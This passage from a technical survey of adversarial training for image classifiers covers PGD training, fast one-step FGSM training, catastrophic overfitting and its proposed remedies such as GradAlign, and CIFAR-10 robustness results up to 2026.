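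From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies only on gradients. They acknowledged that there might be isolated points with a much higher loss that gradient methods cannot find. Such points would resemble the pockets of the 2013 hypothesis, but 100,000 searches per image gave no sign of them.

### Capacity and results

PGD training works only if the network is large enough. Mądry and colleagues began with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. For a given attack, the loss on the adversarial training examples fell as capacity increased. This fits their picture of a decision boundary that has to bend around the permitted changes to every image.

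Kurakin and colleagues had seen a similar effect on ImageNet when they varied the number of filters in Inception v3 from half to twice the usual number. With adversarial training, larger models were consistently more robust to one-step attacks, whereas without it, robustness peaked at an intermediate size.

PGD with 20 steps reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 45.8%, but transferred examples were less harmful. Examples from a separately trained copy of the network left accuracy at 64.2%, and those from an ordinary network with the same design left it at 86.0%, close to the 87.3% on clean images. After one-step training on ImageNet, transferred examples had been more harmful than those computed on the network itself, which is a sign of masked gradients that the CIFAR-10 network does not show.

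PGD training combines parts of both early methods. Like the 2013 method, it searches for hard examples with an optimiser instead of relying on a single gradient. From the 2014 method, it takes the L∞ budget, the sign of the gradient and the practice of generating new examples at every training step. It assumes only that recomputing the gradient during the search leads to changes that are nearly as bad as the worst. It doesn't require errors to form scattered pockets or the loss to be linear across the budget.

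### One-step training returns

PGD training requires a lot of computation. With seven attack steps, each weight update takes eight gradient computations, compared with two for FGSM training and one for ordinary training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) measured a training time of about 83 hours for Mądry's CIFAR-10 network on their own hardware.

Wong and colleagues got the idea for a method that needs less computation from "free" adversarial training, in which Shafahi and colleagues (2019) processed each batch several times, each time using one gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. Each one-step attack starts from the previous perturbation instead of the clean image, and Wong and colleagues suspected that this non-zero start was what made the method work. They therefore started FGSM from a random point drawn uniformly from the L∞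 budget, took one step and clipped the result.

The table compares CIFAR-10 networks trained on perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested against a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. All five used a learning-rate schedule and low-precision arithmetic to shorten training.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
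| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

With fewer passes through the data, the random-start method reached 45% in six minutes. Wong and colleagues said it was as effective as PGD training, which is true of the 45.8% reported for PGD training in 2017. But PGD training with the same modern techniques scored more than four points higher.

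Gradient masking does not explain the gain. Wong and colleagues tested small MNIST networks with an exact verification method, which proves whether any permitted change can fool the network without relying on the attack's gradients. At a budget of 0.1, verified accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Training on one-step examples can therefore produce real robustness, but two of the networks in the table ended with none.

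### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that these networks learn some robustness at first and then abruptly lose it, a collapse they named catastrophic overfitting. Stopping the training just before the collapse preserves part of the robustness. For example, the network trained with FGSM started from the clean image kept 38.86% accuracy under PGD, although its clean accuracy at that point was only 71.14%.

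In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed a CIFAR-10 network through such a collapse. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, and one-step training had been working as the linearity explanation predicts.

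To measure what changed, they compared the direction of the gradient at an image with its direction at a random point nearby:

gradient alignment = average of cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))

Each value of η is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and about 0 if the gradients are perpendicular. It depends only on the gradients' directions, so a steep loss and a shallow one can have the same alignment. In the collapsing network, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data, and the FGSM and PGD perturbations diverged in direction at the same time.

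A network's gradients are well aligned at the start of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that the alignment is at least 0.5 for a wide, single-layer convolutional network with random weights, and they measured 0.85 for an untrained ResNet-18. This agrees with the theorems that random networks are nearly linear over the length of an attack. It also explains why FGSM is a good training attack at first, before the network has learned anything that makes its loss less linear.

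### A single filter can cause the collapse

The collapse can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, small enough to inspect each filter. During the collapse, one filter and its outgoing weights grew much larger than the others. The filter resembled a Laplace filter, which detects edges and strongly amplifies fine noise. Setting this filter to zero after training raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

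On a clean image, the filter's output was negative in most places, so the ReLU units that followed it were inactive. A little noise activated nearly half of them. Each unit contributes to the input gradient only while it is active, so the gradients at the clean image and at a noisy copy came mostly from different units.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that all the units have equal weight, that 2% are active on the clean image, and that 50% are active on the noisy copy, including all of the original 2%. The cosine between the two gradients is

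0.02 / √(0.02 × 0.50) = 0.2

The figure would be even lower if some of the original units became inactive. FGSM uses only the gradient from the 2%, so it does not account for most of the units that determine the loss a short distance away.

In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought a random start prevents the collapse by exposing the network to more varied perturbations. FGSM started from the clean image moves every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, so training never includes smaller changes to individual pixels.

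Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether PGD training needs pixel changes of varied sizes within the budget. They trained with PGD but pushed every pixel's change to the limit, either −ε or ε, before each weight update. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so varied sizes were not essential.

They proposed that random starts help because they shorten the perturbation. When a random shift and the FGSM step have opposite signs, they partly cancel. For a step of size α, the average squared L2 length is

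d × (−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3)

where d is the number of pixel values. With ε = 8/255 and Wong's recommended step of 10/255, the typical change per pixel value is about 7/255. With a step of 16/255, it is the full 8/255, and the benefit disappears, as it did in Wong's experiment. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the image, where the straight-line approximation is more accurate.

If length is what matters, a shorter FGSM step without a random start should also work. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a step of 7/255 from the clean image and got 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with the full step. They stopped all three training runs early to avoid the collapse.

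A random start lets FGSM training work at larger budgets and for longer, but robust accuracy still collapses eventually. The largest budget at which training worked rose from 6/255 to 9/255; at 10/255, robust accuracy was still zero. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through CIFAR-10 to the 70th.

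*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead proposes that random starts help a network recover once the collapse has begun. Its experiment used FGSM without a random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network began to overfit. The network collapsed and recovered several times, and remained robust. A network trained with random starts alone overfitted after about 15,000 batches. Random starts could help in both ways, by shortening perturbations, which makes the collapse less likely, and by helping the network recover from it.

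### Keeping the gradients aligned

A more direct remedy is to penalise the loss of alignment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added the following term to FGSM training, multiplied by a constant that sets its strength, and called the method GradAlign:

average of [1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))]

Unlike the slope penalties described earlier, this penalty affects only the gradient's direction, not its size. Training on the adversarial examples reduces the loss at the end of the step, and the penalty keeps that point close to the worst-case point.

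GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested, up to 32/255, and in training runs of up to 200 passes through the data. It also brought robustness closer to that of ten-step PGD training. Preventing the collapse by intervening on alignment is stronger evidence than observing that alignment and robustness dropped at the same time.

The penalty makes FGSM training about three times slower because it requires the gradient of a gradient. Without the penalty, FGSM training takes about two gradient computations per update, so adding it makes training take roughly as long as PGD training with five steps, which removes most of the time saved by using FGSM.

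Training with two PGD steps also collapsed on CIFAR-10 at large budgets, and adding GradAlign prevented it. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the random-start version failed after three passes through the data but plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had too little computing power to repeat the ImageNet runs, so the reversal may be due to chance.

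### Recent work on the cause and the cure

Later studies looked for earlier signs of the collapse. The 2025 thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* describes "abnormal adversarial examples", for which the one-step attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. This happens when a slight slope in the loss at the image sends the attack in the wrong direction. A few such examples appear before the collapse, while the network still seems robust. The thesis proposes a penalty that discourages them, and reports that it eliminates the collapse with negligible extra computation.

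Two other papers study what a network learns as it collapses. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features shared by several classes, which it used earlier in training. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a network to respond to a hidden trigger in its input, with the one-step perturbation acting as the trigger. This comparison resembles the explanation for label leaking. It also fits the jump in FGSM accuracy, since a network that recognises the perturbation can do well on FGSM examples without resisting any other change.

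As its title indicates, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to gradual movement of the weights that does not show up in the training loss. These accounts describe the collapse at different levels and may all be correct. For instance, weight drift could make the loss more curved near the images, and this curvature could make the one-step perturbations easy to recognise.

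*SORA* (2026) groups the proposed fixes by their main strategy. Some add more random noise to the starting point. Others adjust the step size during training, and one of these sets it separately for each image, according to how closely the starting noise matches the gradient's direction. Another method skips updates where the gradient is negligible, and another starts each attack from perturbations saved earlier in training. There are now so many variants that *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) offers a common framework for comparing them.

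Catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness, is different from robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robust accuracy on test images that also affects PGD training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that networks trained with GradAlign, which prevents the collapse, still became slightly less robust on test images when trained for longer than usual.

### Adversarial training in 2026

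In April 2026, the leading network on the RobustBench leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, up from 45.8% for Mądry's network. The newer figure was measured under AutoAttack, a stronger test than the PGD attack used for Mądry's, but the leading network still fails on more than a quarter of the test images.

Much of the improvement came from additional training data and larger networks. By 2020, according to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, only semi-supervised approaches, which add unlabelled images, had improved on standard PGD training in reliable tests. Wang and colleagues later trained on images generated by diffusion models, and Bartoldson and colleagues produced the leading network by scaling up the generated data, the network and the computation together.

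The gains still come with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The leading CIFAR-10 network is about six percentage points less accurate on such images than the best undefended one, and PGD training lowered the accuracy of the Swin Transformer described earlier by seven points on ImageNet.

A network's robustness also depends on the budget used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that the accuracy of their MNIST network dropped sharply when an attack slightly exceeded the training budget of 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that when the network was retrained at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, training failed at every value above 0.3. As noted earlier, no classifier could succeed at budgets of 0.5 or more.

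Adversarial training means that larger changes to an image are needed to cause an error, but it doesn't eliminate errors. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Paiton and colleagues studied, it increased the distance from images to the decision boundary, but the smallest changes that crossed the boundary were still hard to see. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that after more than a decade of work, neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.
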